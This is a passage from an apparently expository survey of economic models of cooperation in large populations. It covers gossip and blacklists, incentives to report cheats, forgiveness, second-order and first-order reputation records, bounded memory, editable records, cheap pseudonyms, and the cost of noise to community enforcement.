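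Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that blacklists support cooperation among rational players when (1 − δ) log N goes to 0. This holds whether people hear the news from their trading partners or in separate conversations, provided they talk often enough. Gossip cannot do much better because the number of people it reaches can at most double each period, as with contagion. The January 2021 draft shows that even with talk, nobody cooperates if (1 − δ)^(1+ρ) log N goes to infinity for some ρ > 0. The September 2020 draft stated this result without the ρ.

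However, Sugaya and Wolitzky show in the September 2020 draft that for talk to make cooperation possible between people who rarely meet, the number of possible messages must grow exponentially with N. A message must therefore be able to describe the standing of each person in a substantial share of the population, so a general warning about cheats is not enough.

Blacklists are only an approximate equilibrium. A player may hear of so many defectors that she believes only one other rational player is left. The two of them will meet about once every 10,000 periods, and at δ = 0.999 a payoff that far away has a weight below 0.0001. She will therefore defect when they meet, even though he is not on her list. This is extremely unlikely, but players who fear that others believe they are in this situation also have a reason to defect, so cooperation could unravel.

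To prevent this, Sugaya and Wolitzky constructed a more complicated exact equilibrium. All rational players cooperate in the first period, which exposes the bad types. Players then pool what they saw and cooperate only if enough people cooperated in that period. They excuse anyone who defected because this news had not reached them. Each report names everyone who passed it on, so a listener can rely on versions that did not come through the accused. Sugaya and Wolitzky used this equilibrium to prove a folk theorem under the same condition, that (1 − δ) log N goes to 0.

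Keeping the accused out of the chain is sensible. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) found that when players in an anonymous population can add or remove entries in their own records, those who expect to live long enough almost never cooperate.

### Why would a victim tell?

Gossip is useful only if people are truthful and willing to share what they know. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out that fear of reprisal may keep them quiet, and that repaying truth with truth requires repeated meetings, which are rare in the populations that need reputations. In the blacklist scheme, a player's report affects only how others treat a third person, so honesty is optimal but no better for the player than lying.

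A report can also change how far others trust the person who makes it. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, λ times per unit of time on average, and everyone discounts the future at rate r. The ratio λ/r is the discounted number of future meetings and corresponds to δ/(1 − δ). When two people meet, each chooses an effort a, which costs a² and gives the partner a + a². Two partners who both work earn a each, and one who shirks while the other works earns a + a². The temptation g, which is the gain from shirking divided by the cooperative payoff, therefore equals a, so higher effort is harder to sustain. The model has no fixed first best, and the question is how much effort a threat can support.

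When λ/r = 10, a pair that relies only on its own relationship can sustain an effort of at most 10. If everyone had to disclose everything, Ann would lose both partners permanently after cheating either, and this threat would support an effort of 20. But Ann will hide her own offence, and she may meet Carol and cheat her before Bob has warned her. Permanent ostracism then supports an effort of about 13.2, assuming that Bob will report Ann.

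But Bob will not report her. Suppose Ann cheats him and he then meets Carol, who has heard nothing. If he tells Carol, both will shun Ann permanently. Bob and Carol will then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of at most 10, which is worth 110 to Bob (10 now and 100 later). If he says nothing, Carol will choose an effort of 13.2, and he can shirk and earn about 188 at once. Bob will report Ann only if the agreed effort is at most 10, which he and Carol could have sustained without gossip.

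Ali and Miller proved that this holds for any number of players. In any equilibrium where innocent players tell each other everything and shun the guilty forever, nobody can earn more than under bilateral enforcement. To prove this, they consider a player whom everyone except his current partner has cheated. He has no other relationship to lose, so if his partner would trust him with higher stakes than bilateral enforcement can support, he will hide what he knows and cheat. The result holds even though players in the model can only withhold information, not invent it.

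The same difficulty keeps blacklists from being an exact equilibrium, because someone who knows that nearly everyone else is blacklisted has little reason to cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky nevertheless find that the need to make reporting worthwhile does not limit cooperation in their model. The two conclusions are compatible because Sugaya and Wolitzky fix the stakes and let players become very patient relative to log N, so shunning one partner among thousands hardly affects a reporter's incentives. In Ali and Miller's model, patience is fixed and partners can raise the stakes as far as trust allows, so any loss of trust matters.

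### Forgiveness

Temporary ostracism gives Bob a reason to tell Carol about Ann. If Ann will eventually be readmitted, Bob wants to be in good standing when she returns, and he would lose that standing by cheating Carol now. Ali and Miller give each player a separate random clock and let the others forgive a guilty player when that player's clock rings. If r < 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of players, some equilibrium of this kind gives strictly higher payoffs than permanent ostracism. With λ/r = 10, four players are enough.

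The construction needs separate clocks to do better than bilateral enforcement. If everyone were forgiven at the same moment, as with Ellison's public restarts in the contagion model, Bob could cheat Carol and be readmitted together with Ann. With separate clocks, he may still be an outcast when Ann returns.

The need for information therefore limits how long a punishment should last. With a public alarm, the only reason to shorten a punishment was the payoff lost to false alarms. Here nobody makes a mistake, yet a permanent punishment deters less than a temporary one because it discourages the reports that trigger it. Ali and Miller do not claim that their equilibrium is the best one. They say that tuning the rate of forgiveness brings modest gains, and that making guilty players work temporarily while their partners shirk might bring much larger ones. They could construct an efficient equilibrium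 of that kind for three players, but not for four or more, where players may disagree about who is guilty.

*Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication* (Lippert and Spagnolo, 2011) reaches a related conclusion for networks in which news travels through the same relationships in which people cooperate. Contagion is a poor strategy there because it interrupts the flow of information and so delays punishment. Under multilateral repentance, one of the norms they study, punishment lasts for a limited time and the innocent keep cooperating with one another. Their model has fixed stakes and a set schedule of meetings, so the case for forgiveness does not depend on the details of Ali and Miller's model.

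Permanent exclusion can work under some arrangements. If everyone knows when two people have met, silence looks suspicious, and Ali and Miller show that the partners then disclose what happened, provided that they have evidence they cannot fake. Permanent exclusion can also work when only one side can gain by cheating. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2020) studies a market in which buyers pay first and sellers then choose what quality to deliver. A buyer who pays too little gets nothing, so sellers do not need to trust buyers, and a buyer loses no trust by reporting a bad seller. Permanent exclusion then supports as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth, even when no one can verify what people say. If both sides act at once and both can gain by cheating, it again supports no more than bilateral enforcement.

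### Bribed witnesses

A cheat might also pay a witness to keep quiet. Under the blacklist scheme a victim gains nothing by reporting, so a small payment would be enough. The equilibria discussed so far rule out only deviations by one player at a time, so gossip could still fail if two people work together to deceive the rest.

Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009), in *Trust and Social Collateral*, work out how much cooperation is still possible when groups can collude. In their model, a person borrows something valuable without a legal contract, and anyone who breaks a promise to a friend loses that friendship. Suppose the borrower's friendship with the lender is worth 2, and a common friend, whose friendship is worth 3 to the borrower and 4 to the lender, vouches for the loan. The lender can then safely lend something worth up to 5, which is the 2 from the direct friendship plus 3, the smaller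 of the other two values.

The weaker link counts because the borrower and the common friend could collude. Suppose the two values were swapped, so that the borrower's friendship with the common friend was worth 4 and the common friend's with the lender was worth 3. A borrower who kept an item worth 5.5 would lose friendships worth 6 if acting alone. But the borrower and the common friend could keep it together, share the proceeds and lose only their ties to the lender, worth 2 + 3 = 5, so the limit is still 5. Karlan and colleagues prove that in any network the safe amount is the sum of the weakest links over all separate paths between borrower and lender, and that no group can gain by colluding over an item worth less than that.

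Karlan and colleagues answer the bribery objection by arguing that collusion limits how much a community can protect but does not make protection impossible. The same reasoning applies to testimony. An unsuitable job candidate can bribe a referee, so an employer should believe the reference only if the ties between employer and referee are worth more than the profit that depends on the candidate's quality. Karlan and colleagues tested the model on informal loans in two Peruvian shantytowns. Borrowing depended on the weakest link in a chain of acquaintances, which is hard to explain by altruism or by the spread of information alone.

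This ceiling is low among near-strangers. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.999, a relationship with any one partner is worth about a tenth of a period's payoff, so a witness risks little by deceiving that partner. Also, no one else sees the offence, whereas in the lending model everyone can see whether the borrower returned the item.

The victim's bargaining position then protects the community. An exposed cheat would lose almost 1,000 periods of cooperation, so a victim can demand far more than g for keeping quiet. If victims do so, cheating is unprofitable even though nobody else ever hears of it. Cheating remains profitable if the victim settles for less than g. A player whose word can ruin someone may also abuse this power by demanding payment for not making a false accusation.

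## What must a reputation record contain when nobody meets twice?

Gossip can protect a very large population only if people pass on news about a substantial share of its members. If each player instead carries a record, such as a credit history or a seller's rating, others need to look up only the person they are about to deal with. How much cooperation a record can support depends on what it contains, how long entries last and whether players can alter or abandon it.

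Economists study records in a population so large that nobody meets the same partner twice, which they model as a continuum of players. Personal experience is then useless, and so is contagion, because the defections that a cheat sets off never reach the cheat. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021), each player survives to the next period with probability γ, and newcomers replace those who die. Players care about their total payoff over a lifetime, which averages 1/(1 − γ) periods, so γ acts as the discount factor. When two players meet, each sees only the other's record before they play the prisoner's dilemma.

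### Own actions, partners' actions and standing

Suppose Bob meets Carol, who cheated somebody earlier, and both of them defect. A first-order record depends only on a player's own actions, so Bob's record would show that he defected. A second-order record also includes what his partners did, so it would show that he and his partner both defected. An interdependent record can also depend on the partner's record, so it could show that Bob defected against a known cheat. Interdependent records need the most information, because Carol's record may depend on her earlier partners' records, which may depend on the records of people they met before.

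Biologists faced the same choice in explaining indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund's (1998) image scoring model uses first-order records. A player's image improves after every act of help and worsens after every refusal, and players help only partners with good images. The standing model, which goes back to Sugden (1986), uses interdependent records, because refusing to help a person in bad standing does not harm the refuser's own standing.

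Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, identify a weakness in both image scoring and standing. Under image scoring, helping lowers a player's immediate payoff and improves their image by the same amounts whoever the partner is, so a player who gains by helping people with good images would gain just as much by helping people with bad ones. Players will therefore treat the two differently only if they are exactly indifferent between helping and refusing, and several studies have found such equilibria to be unstable. Standing gives players a strict incentive to discriminate, but they must know how their partners behaved, how those partners' own partners behaved, and so on without end. Few groups have that knowledge unless they keep central records or visibly mark offenders.

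### A two-state record that reaches the first best

Second-order records avoid both weaknesses. Suppose every player is in good or bad standing, and newcomers start in good standing. Partners cooperate if both are in good standing; otherwise, both defect. A player in good standing who defects against a cooperator falls into bad standing, and returns to good standing after M periods of mutual defection.

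These rules must distinguish cheating from justified punishment, and they can do so using the partner's action. Someone in bad standing always defects, so justified punishment appears in the record as mutual defection, while cheating appears as defection against a cooperator, so nobody has to look up the partner's past to tell them apart.

All the players want to follow the rules. A player in good standing who meets one in bad standing expects a defection, so cooperating would lose ℓ and bring no later benefit. A player in bad standing expects every partner to defect, and would lose ℓ and delay the return to good standing by cooperating. The remaining temptation is to cheat a partner in good standing. This gains g once and then costs M periods of cooperation, each of which matters only if the player lives to see it. Cheating therefore does not pay when

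g ≤ γ + γ² + … + γ^M.

With γ = 0.99 and g = 1, one period without cooperation lowers a cheater's payoff by 0.99, slightly less than the gain from cheating. Two periods lower it by 1.97, which is enough to deter cheating. Since nobody cheats, nobody is ever in bad standing, and every player earns the first-best payoff of 1.

Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) had already proved a folk theorem for records that depend on partners' status, in a model without noise. Their proof uses permanent punishment, which fails when records contain errors. Suppose an error puts a player into bad standing once in a thousand periods, and players live for a thousand periods on average. With permanent punishment, about half of them are in bad standing at any time. Both partners are in good standing in only a quarter of meetings, so the average payoff is about 0.25. If players live a thousand times longer,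 the payoff is almost 0. With M = 2, only about 0.2% of players are in bad standing however long they live, and the payoff is about 0.996.

Clark and colleagues prove the general result for second-order records. As errors become rare and lives become long, the share of players who cooperate approaches 1, whichever of the two changes happens faster. This works because M depends mainly on g and need not grow with players' lifespans. Their construction covers many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In it, both partners lose their good standing after any outcome other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so a victim suffers along with the cheat. The prisoner's dilemma does not need this severity, since players already prefer to defect against defectors.

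Second-order records require partners to choose before they see each other's choices. If a player in bad standing could move first and cooperate, the partner would have to cooperate too, because defecting against a cooperator would look like cheating. The player in bad standing would then escape punishment. Clark and colleagues note that interdependent records avoid this problem because they identify the partner's standing whatever the partner does.

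Second-order records may also be harder to collect. Someone who reports only a partner's action has no reason to lie, since the report does not affect the reporter's own record, but someone who must also report their own action has a reason to misstate it. Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could obtain this richer information.

### When the record lists only a player's own actions

A first-order record lists a player's own past actions but not their partners', so a player who punishes a cheat by defecting looks the same as a cheat. Let P be the future payoff that a player loses by having one more defection on record. P is the same whatever the partner did. Defecting against a cooperator gains g, so a player cooperates with cooperators only if P is at least g. Defecting against a defector saves ℓ, so a player punishes defectors only if P is at most ℓ. Both conditions can hold only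 if g is no greater than ℓ.

Suppose g = 2 and ℓ = 1.5. If P is above 2, players cooperate with everyone, including defectors. If it is below 1.5, they defect against everyone. If it is between the two, they cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, which is the reverse of what is needed.

Clark and colleagues prove that when g is at least ℓ, constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player strictly prefers the prescribed choice. In any other candidate equilibrium, each player either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone, whatever records their partners have. A good record then brings no better treatment, so nobody has a reason to earn one. The case g = ℓ = 1, used in many of the examples so far, just meets this condition. g also equals ℓ in any exchange of favours where each person gives up a fixed amount to provide the other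 with a fixed benefit, because refusing saves the same amount whatever the other person does.

The condition g < ℓ means that a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less dangerous when others join in. Firms that choose between a high and a low price also satisfy the condition if the low price is more than half the high one. Firms that choose quantities usually have g > ℓ.

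Takahashi (2010) constructed efficient equilibria in which players see all of a partner's past actions but nothing about how earlier partners behaved. Some of these equilibria keep players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to vary their probability of cooperating with the partner's record. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that such equilibria break down if even a small fraction of players follow fixed strategies regardless of their interests, because past defections then help to predict future ones. When g > ℓ, a player gives up less by cooperating with a likely defector, so players cooperate more readily with people who have defected often. A constant defector therefore does better than anyone who cooperates.

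Heller and Mohlin found that when g < ℓ, players can cooperate fully even if each sees only a random sample of two or more of the partner's past actions. They cooperate if the sample contains no defections, defect if it contains at least two, and defect with an intermediate probability if it contains one. That probability balances the immediate gain from defecting with the harm to their own reputation. If they see only one past action, cooperation also requires g ≤ 1.

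The model assumes that players are extremely patient and that their choices depend only on the sample. If strategies can also depend on a player's own history, cooperation remains possible when g < ℓ, but the result for g > ℓ rules out only full cooperation.

Showing more information can make cooperation harder to sustain. If the sample also shows what earlier partners did, Heller and Mohlin's condition for cooperation becomes g < (1 + ℓ)/2. With g = 3 and ℓ = 4, players can cooperate when they see only each other's actions, but not when they see both sides of each encounter. A cheat loses 1 + ℓ = 5 whenever a later partner defects in response, so deterring a gain of 3 requires later partners to defect at least 60% of the time after seeing a defection. At that rate, most people who have defected against a cooperator are ordinary players who were punishing somebody. Observers expect such a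 person to be less likely to defect next time than someone who defected against a defector, so punishment does not fall on defection against cooperators, which is what it has to deter.

This confusion arises because players draw their samples privately. A person doesn't know when their partner has seen a bad sample of their record, so they go on cooperating, and the partner's punishment looks like cheating. In the two-state scheme, both partners see both records, and the one in bad standing defects too. Heller and Mohlin showed that sampled records work in every prisoner's dilemma if they include only what a player did to partners who cooperated, so that defecting against a defector is not recorded.

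### How close simple records come to the first best

In Heller and Mohlin's model, the cooperative equilibria reach full cooperation when players are infinitely patient. When players have limited lives, the results depend on how the record distinguishes old defections from recent ones. Clark and colleagues' *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* studies a record that only counts a player's defections. Players with fewer than K defections cooperate with one another, and everyone defects against a player whose count has reached K. Some tolerance is necessary because errors and justified punishments both raise the count.

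With rare errors and long lives, this scheme supports cooperation only if g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and the share μ of players in good standing cannot exceed ℓ/(1 + ℓ). The limit on μ follows from the choice facing a player who will lose good standing with the next defection. If this player always punishes defectors, good standing lasts until the next meeting with one, which allows about μ/(1 − μ) more cooperative meetings on average. A player who would lose more than ℓ in future payoffs by punishing prefers to cooperate with the defector, so punishment requires μ/(1 − μ) ≤ ℓ, or equivalently μ ≤ ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

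With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, at most about 71% of players can be in good standing. Both partners are in good standing in about 51% of meetings, so the average payoff is about 0.51, well below the first best. Clark and colleagues show that no other scheme does better if loss of standing is permanent and the same rule applies in every period.

In their 2021 article, players reach almost full cooperation by using the dates of past actions. The players divide time into threads, as in Ellison's version of contagion, and judge each other only by what happened in the current thread. This works if g < 1 and ℓ > g, or if g ≥ 1 and ℓ > g + g². For example, if the temptation g is 2, the loss ℓ from being cheated must exceed 6. If neither condition holds and records contain errors, Clark and colleagues prove that the only strict equilibrium is constant defection, assuming that two partners never settle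 on an outcome when another stable outcome would be better for both.

When g is 1 or more, cooperation depends on some players cooperating even with known defectors. These players are one defection away from permanent exclusion, so they would rather lose ℓ than punish anyone. By cooperating, they delay their own exclusion and reduce the number of excluded players. Others then have fewer people to punish and add fewer defections to their own records. The equilibrium also requires newcomers to defect until they have a set number of defections on record, which makes it an unlikely description of an actual community.

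### Refusing to deal

A much simpler solution is to let either partner refuse to deal, which gives both a payoff below 1. Players are not tempted to refuse a cooperator, because cooperating gives them a higher payoff. The community can therefore ignore refusals and treat only defections as offences. Players punish anyone who has defected by refusing to deal with them, and this doesn't damage the punisher's record.

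Clark and colleagues prove that with this option, first-order records support cooperation for any g and ℓ, as errors become rare and lives become long. The proof assumes that trying to deal with someone who refuses lowers a player's payoff at least slightly, so that players strictly prefer to walk away too. They connect the result to a debate about human evolution. Bowles and Gintis, among others, have argued that self-interest cannot explain human cooperation, partly because people find it hard to distinguish deserved punishment from cheating. Baumard and Guala replied that people mostly avoid cheats instead of punishing them. The theorem supports this reply to the extent that people can avoid one another, but neighbours who share a well or a fishery may be unable to.

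### How long should a record last?

If a record drops offences after T periods, no punishment can last longer than T periods. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies lenders and borrowers who meet at random, where lenders can punish a defaulter only by refusing a loan. It finds that when lenders see the exact dates of recent defaults, even a punishment of T periods may not be possible.

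Suppose a default stays on record for five periods. A borrower whose default is about to disappear has as much reason to repay as one with a clean record, since both will be able to borrow next period if they repay now. Lenders therefore profit by lending to this borrower. If all lenders do so, exclusion lasts only four periods. A borrower one period further from the end is then in the same position, so lenders profit by lending to them too. The punishment shrinks until it no longer deters default. Bhaskar and Thomas proved that trust is impossible in every equilibrium that survives slight private differences in players' payoffs.

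Trust returns when lenders learn only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last T periods. Suppose repaying a loan is worth 1 to a patient borrower, and defaulting is worth 4.5 more. A borrower who defaulted *a* periods ago and unexpectedly receives a loan can default again and be excluded for only *a* extra periods, so they repay only if *a* is at least 4.5. With T = 5, only borrowers who defaulted exactly five periods ago would repay. If accidental defaults happen at a steady rate, these are about one in five of the borrowers with a recorded default. A lender who earns 1 from repayment and loses 1 from default expects to lose 0.6 by lending to a borrower with a recorded default, so no lender does.

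A longer record would weaken this protection. With T = 10, borrowers whose defaults are five to ten periods old would repay, and they make up 60% of borrowers with a mark. A lender would then expect to gain 0.2 by lending to someone with a mark, so lenders would stop excluding them. In this example, the record must last long enough to deter default but not so long that most people with a mark would repay.

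The two-state scheme avoids this problem because players in bad standing must defect to recover their standing, even in the last period of their punishment, so nobody can profit by cooperating with them early.

Very short records can also sustain cooperation. In Li and Lukyanov's *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each person plays once when young and once when old. Defecting against a cooperator leaves a mark that only the next partner sees. Some people are honest and always cooperate with a partner who has no mark, while the rest act in their own interest. If defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 1.5 (g = 0.5) and 60% of people are honest, then in equilibrium all the self-interested young cooperate with unmarked partners to avoid the mark.

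Clearing records at random weakens this incentive. With the same figures, cooperation by all the self-interested young is no longer an equilibrium if marks disappear before the next meeting more than about 22% of the time. If marks always disappear, none of them cooperate. Forgiveness helped in Ali and Miller's model because it encouraged victims to report. Here the mark appears automatically, so forgiving it only reduces the penalty for defecting.

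### Records that players can edit

All these schemes assume that players cannot change their own records. Pei studied what happens if they can delete individual entries, as when a restaurant bribes a customer to remove a bad review. A player can then always defect, delete the entry and start the next period with the same record as before. The value of a player's future can therefore never fall, so the only way to encourage cooperation is to raise that value.

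This can happen only a limited number of times, because the value of the future has a maximum. Let δ be the weight that a surviving player puts on the next period, so that the player discounts by δγ overall. Each act of cooperation must raise the average value of the future by at least min(g, ℓ) × (1 − δγ)/(δγ), and this value always lies between 0 and 1 + g. The expected number of periods in which a player cooperates is therefore at most

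((1 + g)/min(g, ℓ)) × δγ/(1 − δγ).

With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, a player cooperates in at most 18 periods on average, however long they live, so players who live for 1,000 periods on average cooperate less than 2% of the time. Longer lives make cooperation a smaller part of each life here, although they usually support cooperation by giving players more to lose. Even if players care about the future almost as much as the present, Pei's bound implies that average cooperation is below about 86% for these payoffs, whatever their lifespan.

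Pei's June 2024 draft covered players who can delete entries. The final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, also covers players who can add false ones. Their expected future payoff can never rise, because a player who could gain from extra entries later would add them now. If the record contains errors, even cooperators sometimes receive bad entries, so each period in which the threat of a bad entry deters defection also lowers a cooperator's expected future payoff. There can therefore be only a limited number of such periods.

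Players with intermediate lifespans can still cooperate to some extent if they can delete entries, but now g must be greater than ℓ. In Pei's equilibrium, players who have cooperated at least once become seniors, who always defect. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with one another, to become seniors. This works because, when g > ℓ, a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. If lives are too long, nearly everyone is a senior and there are too few juniors to make seniority worthwhile. When g ≤ ℓ, Pei proved that nobody cooperates in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. Deleting entries therefore rules out cooperation, in equilibria of this kind, under the same payoffs that let intact first-order records support it. If players can only add entries, some cooperation is still possible when g is less than ℓ, if lifespans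 are intermediate and records are accurate enough.

An online platform could try to restore cooperation by wiping a random share of records each period. For players who can delete entries, this has the same effect as a shorter life. Wiping records may prevent the collapse in cooperation that long lives cause, but the 86% limit still applies.

### Starting afresh under a new name

Taking a new name does less damage than editing a record, because the player loses the good entries along with the bad ones. According to Wolitzky, if players can change names freely, an established player's future can never be worth less than a newcomer's. A community can therefore deter cheating by treating newcomers worse than established members, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

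Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined whether a community could avoid this cost. Each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them, so α corresponds to 1 − γ. Everyone can see the full history of every name, and any player can take a new name for free. If nobody ever makes mistakes, the community can make changing names pointless by having everyone defect forever after a single defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation. The community could instead distrust newcomers only after a period in which someone defected, but in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would almost always be distrusted.

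The simplest remedy is a waiting period during which nobody cooperates with a newcomer. With γ = 0.99 and g = ℓ = 1, a wait of one period is slightly too short, since a cheat who starts again as a newcomer gains 1 and loses about 0.98. With a wait of two periods, the cheat loses about 1.93, which is enough to deter cheating. About 2% of players are then waiting at any time, so both partners are established in about 96% of meetings, and the average payoff is 0.96. A public lottery that adds the second period only 2% of the time would raise the average payoff to about 0.98.

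Friedman and Resnick found a cheaper way to distrust newcomers. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. These dues cost the newcomer 2 each time, while the established player gains 1. Together they lose only 1, compared with 2 if both defect. With α = 0.01, established players need to defect in only about 51% of these meetings. The average payoff is then

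1 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 0.995.

Each player gives up about half a period's payoff over a life that averages 100 periods. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. The loss grows with turnover. If a fifth of the players leave each period, the best payoff is about 0.89.

An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues without any loss of cooperation, since a fee only transfers money. But a fee matters more to some people than to others. Suppose that players stay for ten periods on average and that money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. The fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich player from gaining 1 by cheating, but a poor player gets only about 10 from taking part and so would stay away.

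Friedman and Resnick also propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the identifier with a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that keeps it from learning which identifier it has certified. Players can still use uncertified names, but others defect against anyone who does. Members therefore keep their real identities private but cannot escape their records. This restores almost full cooperation without charging newcomers, as long as the intermediary never certifies the same person twice.

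## How much payoff does noise cost a large community?

The best records in the last section support nearly full cooperation when errors are rare and lives are long. But in many dealings errors are common. A delivery goes missing, or a joint project fails although both partners did their best, and people who hear of it later cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Fudenberg and Wolitzky calculate how high a payoff a large community can still reach when such errors are common, and compare it with the payoff of a fixed pair facing the same noise.

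Their community is the large population of the last section, with survival probability γ, and each meeting is a project like the one in their fixed partnership. The project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. The payoffs 1, 0, 1 + g and −ℓ are averages over good and bad luck, so the first-best payoff is still 1. Before choosing, each partner sees the other's whole history of successes and failures. Unlike second-order records, this history lists both cheating and mutual defection as failures, so punishing a cheat is recorded the same way as cheating.

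### Punishing only some failures

Ordinary contagion would not sustain cooperation under these conditions. If every failure turned a player into a permanent defector, then with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9 only about 1% of players would be cooperating at any time, too few for the threat of losing their cooperation to deter anyone.

Under Fudenberg and Wolitzky's tolerant contagion strategies, players punish only a fraction of failures. Newcomers start in good standing and keep it after every success. After a failure, a random draw, whose result later partners can see, puts the player in bad standing with probability φ. Two players in good standing cooperate, while a player in bad standing defects against everyone for life, and their partners always defect too. One can think of the draw as deciding whether a failure leads to a dispute that people remember. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conjecture that long-lived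 players could do about as well without the draw, by tolerating a fixed number of failures.

Let μ be the share of players in good standing and V the average payoff that such a player expects. An equilibrium has to meet three conditions. The payoff condition is

V = μ².

Two players cooperate only if both are in good standing, which happens in a share μ² of meetings. Newcomers are in good standing and can expect the population's average payoff over their lives, so V has the same value. The incentive condition is

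γpφV ≥ (1 − γ)g.

Defecting against a cooperator gains g once and makes failure certain, which raises its probability by p. With probability φ, a failure then costs the player the whole future, because a player in bad standing earns nothing. The steady-state condition keeps μ constant over time:

μ = 1 − γ + γμ(1 − φ + φpμ).

The players in good standing are the newcomers, who make up 1 − γ of the population, and the survivors who have not lost their standing. A survivor keeps it if their project succeeded, which requires a partner in good standing and good luck, or if the draw would have let them keep it even after a failure.

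The community does best with the lowest φ that still deters cheating. Each failure then costs a player g/p on average, measured in units of one period's cooperative payoff. A player in good standing cooperates in a share μ of periods and has a failure in all but a share pμ of them, so

V = μ − (1 − pμ)g/p.

Setting this equal to μ² gives μ² − (1 + g)μ + g/p = 0, and the larger solution is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p).

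The community's payoff is the square of this number if g is below 1 and p is at least 4g/(1 + g)², and otherwise nobody cooperates.

With g = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the formula gives a payoff of 0.943, and the best φ is about 0.24%, which means the community reacts to one failure in 420. If it reacted to 1% of failures, the payoff would fall to 0.58. If it reacted to more than about 4%, so few players would remain in good standing that players would again gain by cheating.

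As with a shared alarm, longer lives do not raise the payoff, because neither γ nor φ appears in the formula for μ. At γ = 0.999, players live ten times as long and have ten times as many failures, but also ten times as much to lose. The community therefore needs to react to only about one failure in 4,200, and players still spend about 3% of their lives in bad standing. In this example, the threat is severe enough once γ reaches about 0.19.

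### Why a community loses more than a pair

In a fixed pair, the best payoff under the same noise is 1 − (1 − p)g/p, the limit found earlier for a shared alarm. This is the formula for V with μ = 1, because partners who are still cooperating never meet anyone in bad standing. The table compares the payoffs for g = 0.2, and its last column covers a community whose members can refuse to deal with one another.

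| Chance that an honest project succeeds (p) | Fixed pair | Community | Community that can avoid suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.978 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| 0.8 | 0.950 | 0.868 | 0.903 |
| 0.7 | 0.914 | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.583 | 0.751 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.640 |

The pair's payoff falls steadily as noise increases. The community's payoff falls faster, reaches 0.36 at p = 0.556, and then drops to zero. Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that the community's payoff is always lower than the pair's and also falls faster as the temptation g grows.

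The gap arises because one player's bad luck harms the players they meet later. At p = 0.7, players in good standing meet someone in bad standing in about 13% of periods. Each time, they lose that period's cooperation and get a failure on their record. These meetings account for a third of their failures, so some people lose their standing without ever having had bad luck with a cooperating partner.

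To deter cheating, φ times the number of periods a player still expects to live must be about g. A player in bad standing causes a failure with a new partner in each of those periods, and each failure puts that partner in bad standing with probability φ. When noise is rare, each player who loses good standing therefore causes about g others to lose it. With g = 0.2, one accident leads to 0.2 further losses of standing, those lead to 0.04 more, and the total, including the first, is 1/(1 − g), or 1.25. Every meeting also needs both partners to be in good standing, which doubles the loss. For small amounts of noise, the community loses 2/(1 − g) times as much as a pair does, or 2.5 times in this example.

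The rule also explains why cooperation is impossible when g is 1 or more. Each loss of good standing then causes at least one more, so good standing dies out however rare accidents are. At g = 1 and p = 0.95, a pair gets 0.947 and the community gets nothing. Fudenberg and Wolitzky attribute this to the requirement that p be at least 4g/(1 + g)², which they say can hold only if g is at most 1. It can also hold for larger g, such as g = 2 with p = 0.95, but their conclusion is still correct because the formula then gives a share μ above 1.

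### Avoiding suspects

Suppose that either partner can refuse to deal, which gives both a payoff of 0, and that the record shows the refusal as such or leaves it out. Players in good standing then stay away from suspects and collect failures only from projects with cooperating partners. If c is the share in good standing, such a player expects

V = c − c(1 − p)g/p,

which is c times the pair's payoff. Since V must again equal c², c equals the pair's payoff, and the community gets the square of it. With g = 0.2 that is 0.956 at p = 0.9 and 0.836 at p = 0.7.

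The improvement is much larger when the temptation to cheat is strong, because no player can damage another's standing. At g = 1 and p = 0.95, the community's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.90. As with first-order records, refusing helps because nobody can mistake it for cheating. A record that showed whether a player's partner was in bad standing could also excuse the player for not cooperating with that partner. Fudenberg and Wolitzky leave open how much such interdependent records could improve on their result.

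Even with avoidance, the community's payoff stays below the pair's because players fall into bad standing at different times. When a pair stops cooperating, both partners lose the same periods. In the community, a suspect loses periods, and so do the people who meet the suspect. If players in good standing could always find one another, the community's payoff would equal the pair's.

Contagion also requires that both sides can be blamed for a failure, as in a joint project. In Bhaskar and Thomas's credit market, only the borrower can cheat, and a lender who turns away a defaulter does not get a bad record for it. Fudenberg and Wolitzky note that a community can do as well as a fixed pair in that setting.

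### When partners miss a chance to cooperate

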